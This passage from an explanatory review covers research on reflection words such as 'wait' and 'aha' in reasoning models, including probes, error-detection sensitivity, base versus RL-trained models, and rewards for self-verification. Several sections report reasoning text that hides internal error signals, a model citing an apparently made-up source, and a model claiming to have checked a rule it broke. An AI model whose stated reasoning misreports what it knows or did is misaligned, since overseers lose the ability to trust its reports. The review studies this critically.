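A value near zero means both methods gained accuracy at about the same rate. R1's gap differs sharply between the two tests, but GPT-OSS's gap on GPQA is still about half its gap on MMLU. The GPT-OSS figure for the probe is also less certain, because the researchers trained the probe on MMLU and it predicted only about 51% of the model's GPQA answers, averaged over the response.

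The gap on MMLU depends partly on the instructions given to Gemini, the reader. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A response that discusses each option fairly before choosing one would therefore produce a gap, even if it concealed nothing.

### Reflection in confident responses

If reflections were only a habit of style, they should be as common when the model is sure of its answer as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of "inflection point" in the text: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They selected the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 responses qualified.

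These consistently confident responses had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. Reflection is therefore about twice as common when the model is less confident, which is good evidence that it isn't only a habit.

The paper's abstract goes further and says that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The published rates imply that roughly 15% of R1's inflection points came from the consistently confident responses, which contained about 28% of the steps. The other responses did not all have large shifts either, since one whose confidence rose from 85% to 95% would count among them. Gemini was also instructed to flag only genuine changes of course, so it may have left out many of the empty double-checks that habit would produce.

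The researchers also tested whether the probe's prediction changes near the marked step. They counted a shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as otherwise. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and inflection points were weak predictors of later shifts on both tests.

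The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. The main text reports that its inflection points tend to come before shifts on both tests. But according to the appendix, 59% of the windows after a shift on MMLU contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of the others, and the pattern reversed on GPQA. Changing the window or the threshold also changed the results substantially. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the timing follows no consistent pattern, even though single cases can look clear. In a question about Python, for example, the probe switched answers at about the step where R1 identified the version as Python 3, not Python 2.

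Other work also finds that the word alone is a poor guide to whether a model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point at which three models settled on an answer and counted the markers that opened sentences before and after it. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent in both places. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the jump in the probability of the answer. It calls the earlier ones "rethink" and the later ones "recall", because the later ones typically introduce a double-check or a summary. These labels depend only on position, so they don't show whether a particular "rethink" caused the jump.

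### Uncertainty about the next word

Many studies use a cheaper measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy at each token is −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. It is higher when the model is less certain which token comes next. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response and found that "wait", "check", "hold", "maybe" and "perhaps" were among the most frequent. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on R1's responses gave lower probabilities to sentences containing "wait" or other self-reflection, and took this as a sign of uncertainty.

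However, high entropy can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the answer. Suppose a model has just written "17 × 24 = 408" and gives a probability of 25% each to "So", "Thus", "Therefore" and "Wait". The entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, although three of the four words would lead straight to the same answer. Entropy can also be low when the model is wrong. If it gives 99% to a wrong digit and 1% to the right one, the entropy is 0.06. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that in two Qwen models, entropy fell over the course of a solution at a similar rate whether the solution was right or wrong.

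*ReflCtrl* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring entropy in the step before a reflection, which excludes the unpredictability of the marker itself. Across 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps, entropy was significantly higher in steps just before a reflection. The study also computed a direction in the model's activations associated with reflection, and found that a response's position along this direction helped predict whether the final answer was right.

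### "Wait" as an alarm

To test whether markers respond to errors, Kou and colleagues took the beginnings of solutions in which every step was correct and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, so they knew where the error was. They had checkpoints from OLMo-3's zero-RL run continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences.

The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share with a marker when there was no error. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′:

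d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A marker that was equally common in both cases would have a d′ of 0. For "wait" alone, the results were:

| Checkpoint | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| End of zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The model wrote "wait" more readily by the end of training, including after correct steps, but this can't explain the whole increase in hits. If sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 0.77 while false alarms rose to 25.4%, the hit rate would have reached only about 54%. When Kou and colleagues counted any revision marker, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09.

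The result contradicts the view that "wait" had become an empty word, a loss of meaning linguists call bleaching. The researchers had predicted the opposite result, that false alarms would rise and sensitivity would not.

The improvement may be specific to this kind of training. In OLMo-3 models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, d′ for any marker rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single training run. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes or a bad choice of method.

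A sensitive alarm can still be wrong most of the time if errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps contain an error and that the rates from the experiment apply:

| Checkpoint | "Wait" after the 50 errors | "Wait" after the 950 correct steps | Share of "waits" that follow an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24 | 189 | 11% |
| End of zero-RL | 37 | 241 | 13% |

Training reduces the number of errors not followed by a "wait" from 26 to 13, but about 87% of the "waits" still follow a correct step. This is one reason corrective reflections can be rare even in a model whose markers respond to errors.

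The other reason is that a model can notice an error without repairing it. Kou and colleagues recorded whether a marker appeared, not whether the model corrected the planted error. According to Qwen2.5-7B's labels, the share of markers soon followed by a revision fell from 51% to 42% over the run, but this is the judge that got the direction of the trend in revisions wrong. Kou and colleagues also tried to reduce false alarms by blocking markers after low-entropy steps. They tested this on four models, and it failed the criteria they had set in advance.

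### Correctness in the activations

The probe in *Reasoning Theater* predicts what the model will answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct. They split responses from six reasoning models into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and applied the probes to the hidden state at the end of each chunk to assess the answer in that chunk.

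AUROC measures the chance that a probe rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general sign of correctness.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the probe could predict correctness before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of this model's answers on MATH were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would do almost as well as that peak. The AUROC is better evidence because always predicting "right" doesn't raise it.

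The researchers then used the probe to stop the reasoning early. When they stopped at the first answer it rated at least 90% likely to be right, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy fell to 88.2%. So the model often keeps reasoning and rechecking after its activations contain enough information to predict that the answer is right. But the probe learned from thousands of labelled answers which patterns go with correct ones, and the model may have no mechanism for using those patterns to decide when to stop, so the result doesn't show that the model has already formed a confidence estimate that it fails to use.

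### Errors that the text doesn't admit

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar signal for wrong answers. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B distinguished right responses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong responses and 4.87 for right ones.

The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step of the reasoning, while a classifier that used only the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. But their classifier relied on word frequencies, so it couldn't follow an argument or check a calculation. A capable reader might have found some of the same errors in the text.

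They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

1. **Steering:** they subtracted the direction associated with errors from the hidden states as the model wrote. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
2. **Selection:** they sampled 12 responses to each problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger, while taking the most common answer gave 75% for both. At least one of the 12 was right on 88% and 91% of problems.
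3. **Retrying:** asking for a revision every time cost both models 3 points. Asking only when the first answer really was wrong gained 1 point.
4. **Patching:** they blended hidden states from a right response into a new attempt. An equal blend reduced accuracy from 65% to 0% in the smaller model and from 33% to 7% in the larger.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. The probe's failure to select correct responses suggests that part of the result may simply reflect how hard the problems are. A probe that detected only difficulty could separate right from wrong responses well across a mixed set of problems, but it would be useless for choosing among 12 responses to the same one. When the researchers compared right and wrong responses to the same problem, the probe did rate the wrong ones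 as more likely to contain errors in the smaller Qwen model, but the difference was moderate.

The probe scored 0.85 overall on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model tested. But on the 14 problems where the model gave both right and wrong responses, the difference went slightly the other way and could easily be chance. The evidence that a probe detects errors and not just difficulty is therefore weakest for the kind of model that often writes "wait".

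Patching is also a crude test, because blending in hidden states from different text could disrupt a model whatever those states represent. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although that probably means it solved only two more problems out of 15. The interventions do show that, at least in these two models, an internal signal that a response is likely to be wrong isn't enough to repair it. When the models tried again, they mostly repeated their mistakes or made new ones.

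### The state just before "wait"

The studies described so far treat confidence or correctness as a single quantity, whereas Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for anything in the activations that makes "wait" more or less likely as the next word. They used a crosscoder to break down the activations in one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model into 32,768 features, each a direction that is active only some of the time. They estimated each feature's effect on the probability of "wait", then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

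Strengthening the features that promote "wait" often produced nothing but "wait wait wait". The features that suppress it were more varied. In a problem about three primes that add up to 100, strengthening one of them made the model go back to its initial approach, while strengthening another made it write "I don't know" repeatedly. Others were active when the model was finishing its reasoning. The model therefore seems able to continue in several ways just before "wait", and doubt is only one of the things that affect which way it continues.

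Most of these descriptions come from steering on a single problem. The researchers also steered four features, one at a time, on 100 problems from MATH-500. All four made responses longer, by a median of 310 to 526 tokens. Accuracy was 81% without steering and 84%, 81%, 79% and 61% with it. The drop to 61% came from steering a feature that promotes "wait". Changing the internal state behind a marker can therefore lengthen responses without improving accuracy.

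### When the first impression is wrong

Reflection can also begin when a model's written reasoning is right but conflicts with a wrong initial guess inside the model. *The First Impression Problem* argues that a model forms a guess as soon as it processes the question, and that it reflects more when its reasoning disagrees with this guess. The researchers estimated the guess by making the model answer 64 times without reasoning.

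R1 solved 76.7% of AIME 2024 problems with reasoning, but its most common direct guess for each problem was right only 3.3% of the time. Across three models and three kinds of task, responses were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were furthest from the final answer. The reasoning before the first answer was about the same length in both halves, so harder questions don't seem to explain the extra text.

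In one example, a model counts the r's in "strawberry" and correctly gets three, although its quick guess is two. It then writes, "Wait, but I think I might be making a mistake here". On similar counting questions, the model's attention to the question rose more than fourfold when it reflected. The researchers suggest that this renewed attention to the question brings back the guess of two.

They tested this by deleting the question as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached its first answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on the counting questions and slightly higher accuracy on the harder tests. But without the question, the model has nothing to check its answer against, so it might stop earlier even if it had never formed a guess.

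In a second experiment, the researchers changed the model's guesses by fine-tuning it on statements that gave wrong answers to counting questions it had previously guessed well. Its responses to those questions became 28% longer than those of a model trained on wrong statements about other questions, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%. Training on correct statements about questions it had guessed badly made responses 31% shorter and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. Some of the shortening may come from having been taught the answer, but that doesn't explain the longer responses as easily. If the account is right, a "wait" in these cases reflects a real disagreement inside the model, but the model would do best to keep the answer it already has.

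## Does more reflection after training show newly learned reasoning?

Over OLMo-3's zero-RL run, "wait" became more common and also a better sign that an error had just occurred, so training changed more than the model's style. Whether a change like this amounts to new reasoning is a further question, and researchers have defended four answers:

- Emergence: reinforcement learning gives the model an ability to reflect that it didn't have before. DeepSeek's original reading of R1-Zero was close to this. The best argument for it is that nobody rewards the checks or shows the model how to make them, yet they multiply as accuracy rises.
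- Selection: the base model already reflects, sometimes usefully, and training makes the useful kind more frequent. An outcome reward can only reinforce what a model happens to write, so a behaviour has to appear at least occasionally before training can spread it.
- Timing: the base model already knows how to check and backtrack, and training mainly teaches it when to do so. If so, triggering those skills at the right moments should make a base model perform almost as well as its trained version.
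- Misleading words: terms such as "aha" describe what a person would mean by the text, which may have little to do with what the text does for the model. A reward for correct answers puts no pressure on the text to be valid reasoning.

Training could both select for reflection that the base model already produced and teach the same model when to use it. Reflective wording could also be a poor sign of actual reasoning, whichever of the other explanations is correct.

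### Rising counts and printed examples

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. They report that it spontaneously developed several advanced behaviours, including self-verification.

The paper's evidence for self-verification is one printed response. The problem is to find how much liquid a horizontal cylindrical tank holds when filled to a depth of 2 feet. The model calculates the volume, compares it with a standard formula and rechecks an integral. Both checks confirm an answer that was already right. The main text doesn't report how often either the trained model or its base model verifies its answers, so the example can't show that training created the behaviour or even made it more common.

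Tang and colleagues print another response as an example of "context anxiety", in which a model rushes to a guess as it nears what it takes to be its token limit. The model has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. Each pair of one horizontal and one vertical line forms a triangle with the diagonal, unless all three lines meet at a point. There are 11 lines in each direction, so the answer is 121 − 11 = 110. The model stops counting and guesses 20. It then writes that it found a reference to a similar problem and concludes, "So yes, 2 × 10 = 20." This is also a confirmatory reflection on a wrong answer, and the model seems to have made up the source it cites.

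A smaller model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward before it verified its work and structured its responses. Tang and colleagues take the contrast with the larger model as evidence that reflection emerges with scale. That is possible, but the larger base model may already have verified its work more often. The first training stage also favoured long responses, and the model's responses kept growing even on easy problems that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. Some of the checking may have come with the extra length.

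Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team trained Qwen2.5-32B in mathematics and code and reported the results in *SRPO* (2025). The team counted responses that contained at least one phrase from three groups: rechecking ("recheck", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploring ("another way", "hold on"). The counts rose over training, and from this the team concluded that the model "develops 'self-verification' ability".

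That conclusion doesn't follow, because a response with a single "but" counts as much as one that recomputes every step. The responses also got longer during the run, which can inflate such counts, as it can with DeepSeek's. If a phrase turns up at random once every 2,000 tokens, about 22% of 500-token responses will contain it, and about 86% of 4,000-token responses. The team did not measure how often the checks corrected a mistake.

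### What the starting model contributes

The gains from reinforcement learning depend on the base model, which suggests that training does not create reflection from nothing. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical training on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Liu and colleagues had used. Both models started at a similarly low level, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

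GPT-4o-mini labelled four behaviours in their responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed much more of all four before training. To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviours, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The results depended on what the priming examples contained:

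| Priming examples for Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Solutions that show the behaviours | matches or exceeds Qwen |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong solutions | same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | about 30–35% |

The placeholder text rules out the idea that Llama only needed permission to write more. The result with wrong solutions is the most informative, since it shows that Llama didn't need to see how to get the right answer. It needed examples of trying something, noticing that it failed and trying something else, and the reward did the rest. (A wrong solution can still contain sound checks, such as rejecting 280 because it is too high, so the examples were not wrong in every respect.)

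Priming had been specific to Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of web documents that contained the behaviours and had been rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, this version did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on documents with few of the behaviours improved little.

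These experiments suggest that training selects among behaviours a model already has rather than creating new ones, at least for small models and short runs. When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, training increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. However, a rare behaviour has few chances to appear in 250 steps with four responses per puzzle, so the unprimed Llama might still have developed it in a run as long as DeepSeek's.

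Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing out many of its checks. It had been commenting on failed attempts with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but it began to try one combination after another without comment until one worked. A count of verification phrases would have shown a decline in checking even though the model was still searching for the answer.

### What the base model can solve in many attempts

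Another way to look for new reasoning is to ask whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model can't solve at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

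pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Training makes the model far better at problem A, but it loses a rare approach that sometimes solved problem B:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but much worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in every mathematics benchmark and model family they tested. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

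With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models rarely solved. For the base model, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such grade-school problems, and to 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. They also picked out correct base-model responses to the hardest AIME problems from 2,048 samples. These tended to be long and reflective, which is direct evidence that some of the base model's successes already contained reflection.

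Yue and colleagues go further and say that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist in the base model. They support this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens)

The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as the likelier of its own responses. But the comparison covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. If a 1,000-token response contains one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, the response's perplexity is only about 1.4% higher than if the model had been certain of that token.

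Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let the trained model overtake its base. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curriculum training can do the same. Tang and colleagues found that their zero-RL model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening.

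Even the discovery phase doesn't clearly show newly learned reasoning. Tang and colleagues say that training unlocked patterns "that were dormant during pretraining", and that reinforcement learning can't supply concepts missing from the pretraining data. Some of the early rise may also come from learning to finish a response and put the answer in the required format, which base models often fail to do.

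A deeper difficulty with pass@k is that it can make more reliable use of existing skills look like a new ability. Suppose a problem requires six successful checks in a row, and the base model has a 10% chance of making each one. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of including a success. If training raises the chance of making each check to 90%, the model will solve the problem 53% of the time. It would then appear to have gained a new ability under pass@1024, even though the base model could already make each check some of the time. Whether that counts as new reasoning depends partly on what one means by "new".

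### Supplying the timing from outside

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the timing account by building hybrids of a base model and its trained version:

1. They used a small neural network to sort the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, based on its activations. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal.
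2. For each category they found a steering direction in the base model that pushes it towards that kind of step.
3. The base model then wrote the solution. Whenever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, its activations determined which category to apply, and the researchers steered the base model in that direction.

They report how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

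gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

The clearest comparison is again between Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (zero-RL) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (fine-tuned on R1's traces), which share a base model.

| Trained model and test | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Zero-RL, MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
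| Fine-tuned on traces, GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned on traces, MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across four zero-RL models and three tests, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average while steering at most about 12% of the tokens. For models fine-tuned on traces, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered 11%, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely fine-tuned models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning after finding that a model fine-tuned on R1's traces stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

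The trained model helps the hybrid a lot by reading every line and flagging each point where its own output would differ, but the flags alone don't explain the result. When the researchers kept the flags but chose the category at random, the hybrid recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap for the two models they tested, compared with about 77% for the full method. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

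The timing account is less convincing on harder problems. For the two larger zero-RL models, the hybrids left 40% to 51% of the gap unexplained on the two sets of competition problems. The rest could be newly learned skill, or existing skill that a dozen steering directions are too crude to trigger. The gap also includes any accuracy the base model loses through poor formatting, which steering may fix without improving its reasoning. The experiment also tested reasoning steps in general, not reflection markers specifically. In Kou and colleagues' tests, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B almost never wrote "wait", so if it learned when to check its work during training, it doesn't mark those checks with that word.

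### The objection to "aha"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to how people on all sides of the debate read these texts. A person who says "aha" is reporting a sudden change of mind. They argue that a language model has no such internal state to report, and that writing "aha" changes the next step only by adding a token to the model's context.

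This correctly describes how the model runs but leaves open what the word indicates. The activations that made "aha" a likely next word depend on the earlier text and may encode a contradiction in it. In OLMo-3, for example, "wait" carries some information about errors, even if nothing in the model resembles a human insight.

Their maze experiments are a stronger argument. They trained models on mazes and the search records of A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, so that a program could check whether the models' own search records were valid. The validity of a record was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path. They then trained models on mazes paired with records from different mazes, so the records no longer described how to solve the maze they accompanied. These models were at least as accurate. Applying GRPO to them improved accuracy further, but the validity of their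 records remained very low.

So outcome reward can improve a model's answers without making its intermediate text any more valid. It's harder to say how far this extends to R1-Zero, because formal records of a maze search are very different from mathematical argument in English. In Bogdan and colleagues' example about binary digits, the model's change of method did lead it to the right answer. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research like Bogdan's from their criticism. They object to users trusting the text as an explanation, and cite their own experiment, in which seeing a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

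### Observations that would separate the positions

Most of the disagreement becomes testable once the chance of correcting an error is split in two:

chance of correction = (chance of starting a check after an error) × (chance that the check repairs the error)

Suppose a base model starts a check after 20% of its errors and 40% of those checks succeed, so it corrects 8% of its errors. If training makes it check after 60% of its errors, it corrects 24%, and the timing account is right. If training instead raises the success rate of its checks to 80%, it corrects 16%, and it has become better at checking. Reflection markers would probably triple in the first case and hardly change in the second, so counting them could miss the improvement that best qualifies as learning.

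Kou and colleagues came close to measuring the first figure by planting errors. That figure rose over OLMo-3's training run, and false alarms rose much less, which supports the timing account. The researchers did not measure repair. Someone could measure it by giving the base model and the trained model the same unfinished solutions, telling both where the error is, and comparing how often they fix it. If the base model did equally well, training would have taught the trained model little about repair.

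If the trained model did better, the next step would be to sample the base model thousands of times on the errors it had failed to correct. Occasional successes would suggest that training made an existing ability more reliable, while no successes would be the best evidence yet that training taught a new one. Both models should have the same prompt and token limit, since longer responses could otherwise be mistaken for greater skill.

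A different experiment would test the objection to human terms. Researchers could replace the content of a model's check with content from a check on another problem, keep phrases such as "let me verify", and let the model continue. If accuracy didn't change, the meaning of the check would have had little effect on the answer.

### Reflection on open-ended tasks

Nearly all the evidence on these positions comes from open models solving mathematics problems or number puzzles, where a program can check the single right answer. None of it covers the strongest models of late 2026. As Kambhampati and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users their models' raw reasoning, which makes such studies difficult for outsiders.

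In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needs an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that takes some thought, so many different questions are acceptable. In one task the models had to invent new questions, and in the other they had to find existing trick questions that were not already on a published version of the test. Three language models judged each question, and it failed if any of them rejected it. The eight models then reflected on their failures and tried again.

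The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. It could not have fallen, because questions that passed the first time kept their pass. The success rate of the second attempts is more informative, and the published averages are enough to calculate it:

| Task | First attempts that passed | Second attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a question | 17% | 13% |
| Find a question | 29% | 44% |

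A second attempt was more likely to succeed than a first when the models could search their memory for a suitable puzzle, but not when they had to invent something. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection that Weatherhead and colleagues tried. About 85% of the failed retries broke the same kind of rule as before, but a few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%.

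Going by the published pass rates, the five reasoning models improved as much as the three others, by about 22 points. This is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways and reflected only after the judges had flagged a failure. A better test would give the same open-ended task to a base model and its zero-RL version and see which one detects its own violations.

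One of the printed cases shows that a model can state a check without catching its error. While looking for a question that wasn't on the test, o4-mini considered the well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It noted the rule against copying, wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, and submitted it, although the riddle is one of the test's standard questions. On the retry, o4-mini defended the same choice and submitted it again.

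## How can checking itself be rewarded?

Outcome reward gives a useful check and an idle one the same credit if both appear in responses that end in the right answer. Developers who want models to check their work better have therefore added a separate reward for checking. Their designs differ mainly in what earns it:

- A correct verdict: the model judges whether its own answer is right, and the reward depends on whether the judgment is true.
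- A better second attempt: the reward depends on how the answer changes after the model reflects.
- A sound critique: another model assesses whether the faults that the first one reports are real.
- The presence of reflection: the model is rewarded for writing reflective text at all, sometimes only if the final answer is right.

Any of these rewards could raise final accuracy without making a model better at fixing its mistakes. The model's first answers may improve instead, as they did when Kang and colleagues trained models on reflective text, or it may just stop changing correct answers to wrong ones.

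### Correct verdicts

RISE, a method that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Trust, But Verify*, trains a model to solve problems and grade its own solutions in the same run:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A program scores each one 1 if the final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it is not in the required box.
2. Some of these solutions go back to the model with a prompt that explains the scale and asks for a brief analysis and a score.
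3. The program compares the model's score with the true one. A match earns 1, a mismatch −0.5, and a missing score −1.
4. PPO updates the model on both tasks together, with one grading task for every eight problems.

The baseline was trained the same way but without the grading. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column is the share of verdicts that would be correct if the RISE model called all its answers wrong, assuming every answer was in a box.

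| Model | Right answers, baseline → RISE | Correct verdicts, baseline → RISE | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 57.1% |

Verdicts became much more accurate, but answers hardly improved. The smallest model's verdicts were correct 74.5% of the time, but it gets three quarters of the problems wrong, so it could have matched that figure by rejecting every answer. The baseline seems to have approved most answers, since its verdict accuracy of 26.8% is close to the 24.0% it would get by approving all of them. Much of the improvement may come from switching from approving most answers to rejecting most of them. Still, the model did learn to tell some right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, where it solves 54.6% of the problems, 75.9% of its verdicts were correct.

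The small improvement in answers doesn't seem to depend on accurate verdicts. When the researchers built the grading tasks from the finished baseline model's solutions instead of the current model's own, its verdicts became much less accurate but its answers were about as good. RISE also appears to add its grading tasks on top of the baseline's training, so extra practice could explain part of the improvement.

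The verdicts are more useful for choosing among several answers. With four answers per problem, weighting each vote by the model's own verdict beat ordinary majority voting by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model.

RISE had little effect on how often models used words such as "verify" and "recheck" while solving problems. These words appeared in 6.5% of the 7B model's responses, up from 5.5%. In the paper's example, the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The baseline answers 222 and verifies that it is divisible by 2 and 3, without checking 5. The RISE model answers 2220 and verifies it properly. Its check is better, but its answer was already right before the check began, so the example doesn't show a check fixing an error.

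In *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model judges its own answer as part of its response. If it judges the answer wrong, it tries again, and if it judges the answer right, the response ends. The researchers first fine-tuned three models on 3,000 to 4,600 examples each. The examples contained a model's own failed attempts, each followed by a check that catches the error, and then a correct solution. The failed attempts served only as context, so the models did not learn to imitate them.

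The researchers also compared two ways of checking an answer. Existing models tend to solve the problem again. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly identified 91.2% of right first answers but only 56.7% of wrong ones. When it examined the answer without re-solving the problem, it identified 82.8% of right answers and 68.0% of wrong ones. The researchers used the second method for fine-tuning because the first is biased towards approving answers.

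They then applied reinforcement learning in two versions. One gives the whole response +1 if its last answer is right and −1 otherwise. The other scores each step separately, giving +1 to a right answer or a check with a true verdict, and −1 otherwise.

If a response to 17 × 24 reads "398", "incorrect", "408", "correct", the step rewards are −1, +1, +1 and +1, while the outcome version gives all four steps +1, including the wrong answer. The step version then subtracts the average reward of steps with the same history, so a check on a wrong first answer is compared only with other checks on wrong first answers. If 60% of those checks catch the error, their average reward is 0.2, and a check that catches it gets an advantage of +0.8 before a penalty for drift.

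This is the average accuracy on seven mathematics tests:

| Starting model | After fine-tuning | With step rewards | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
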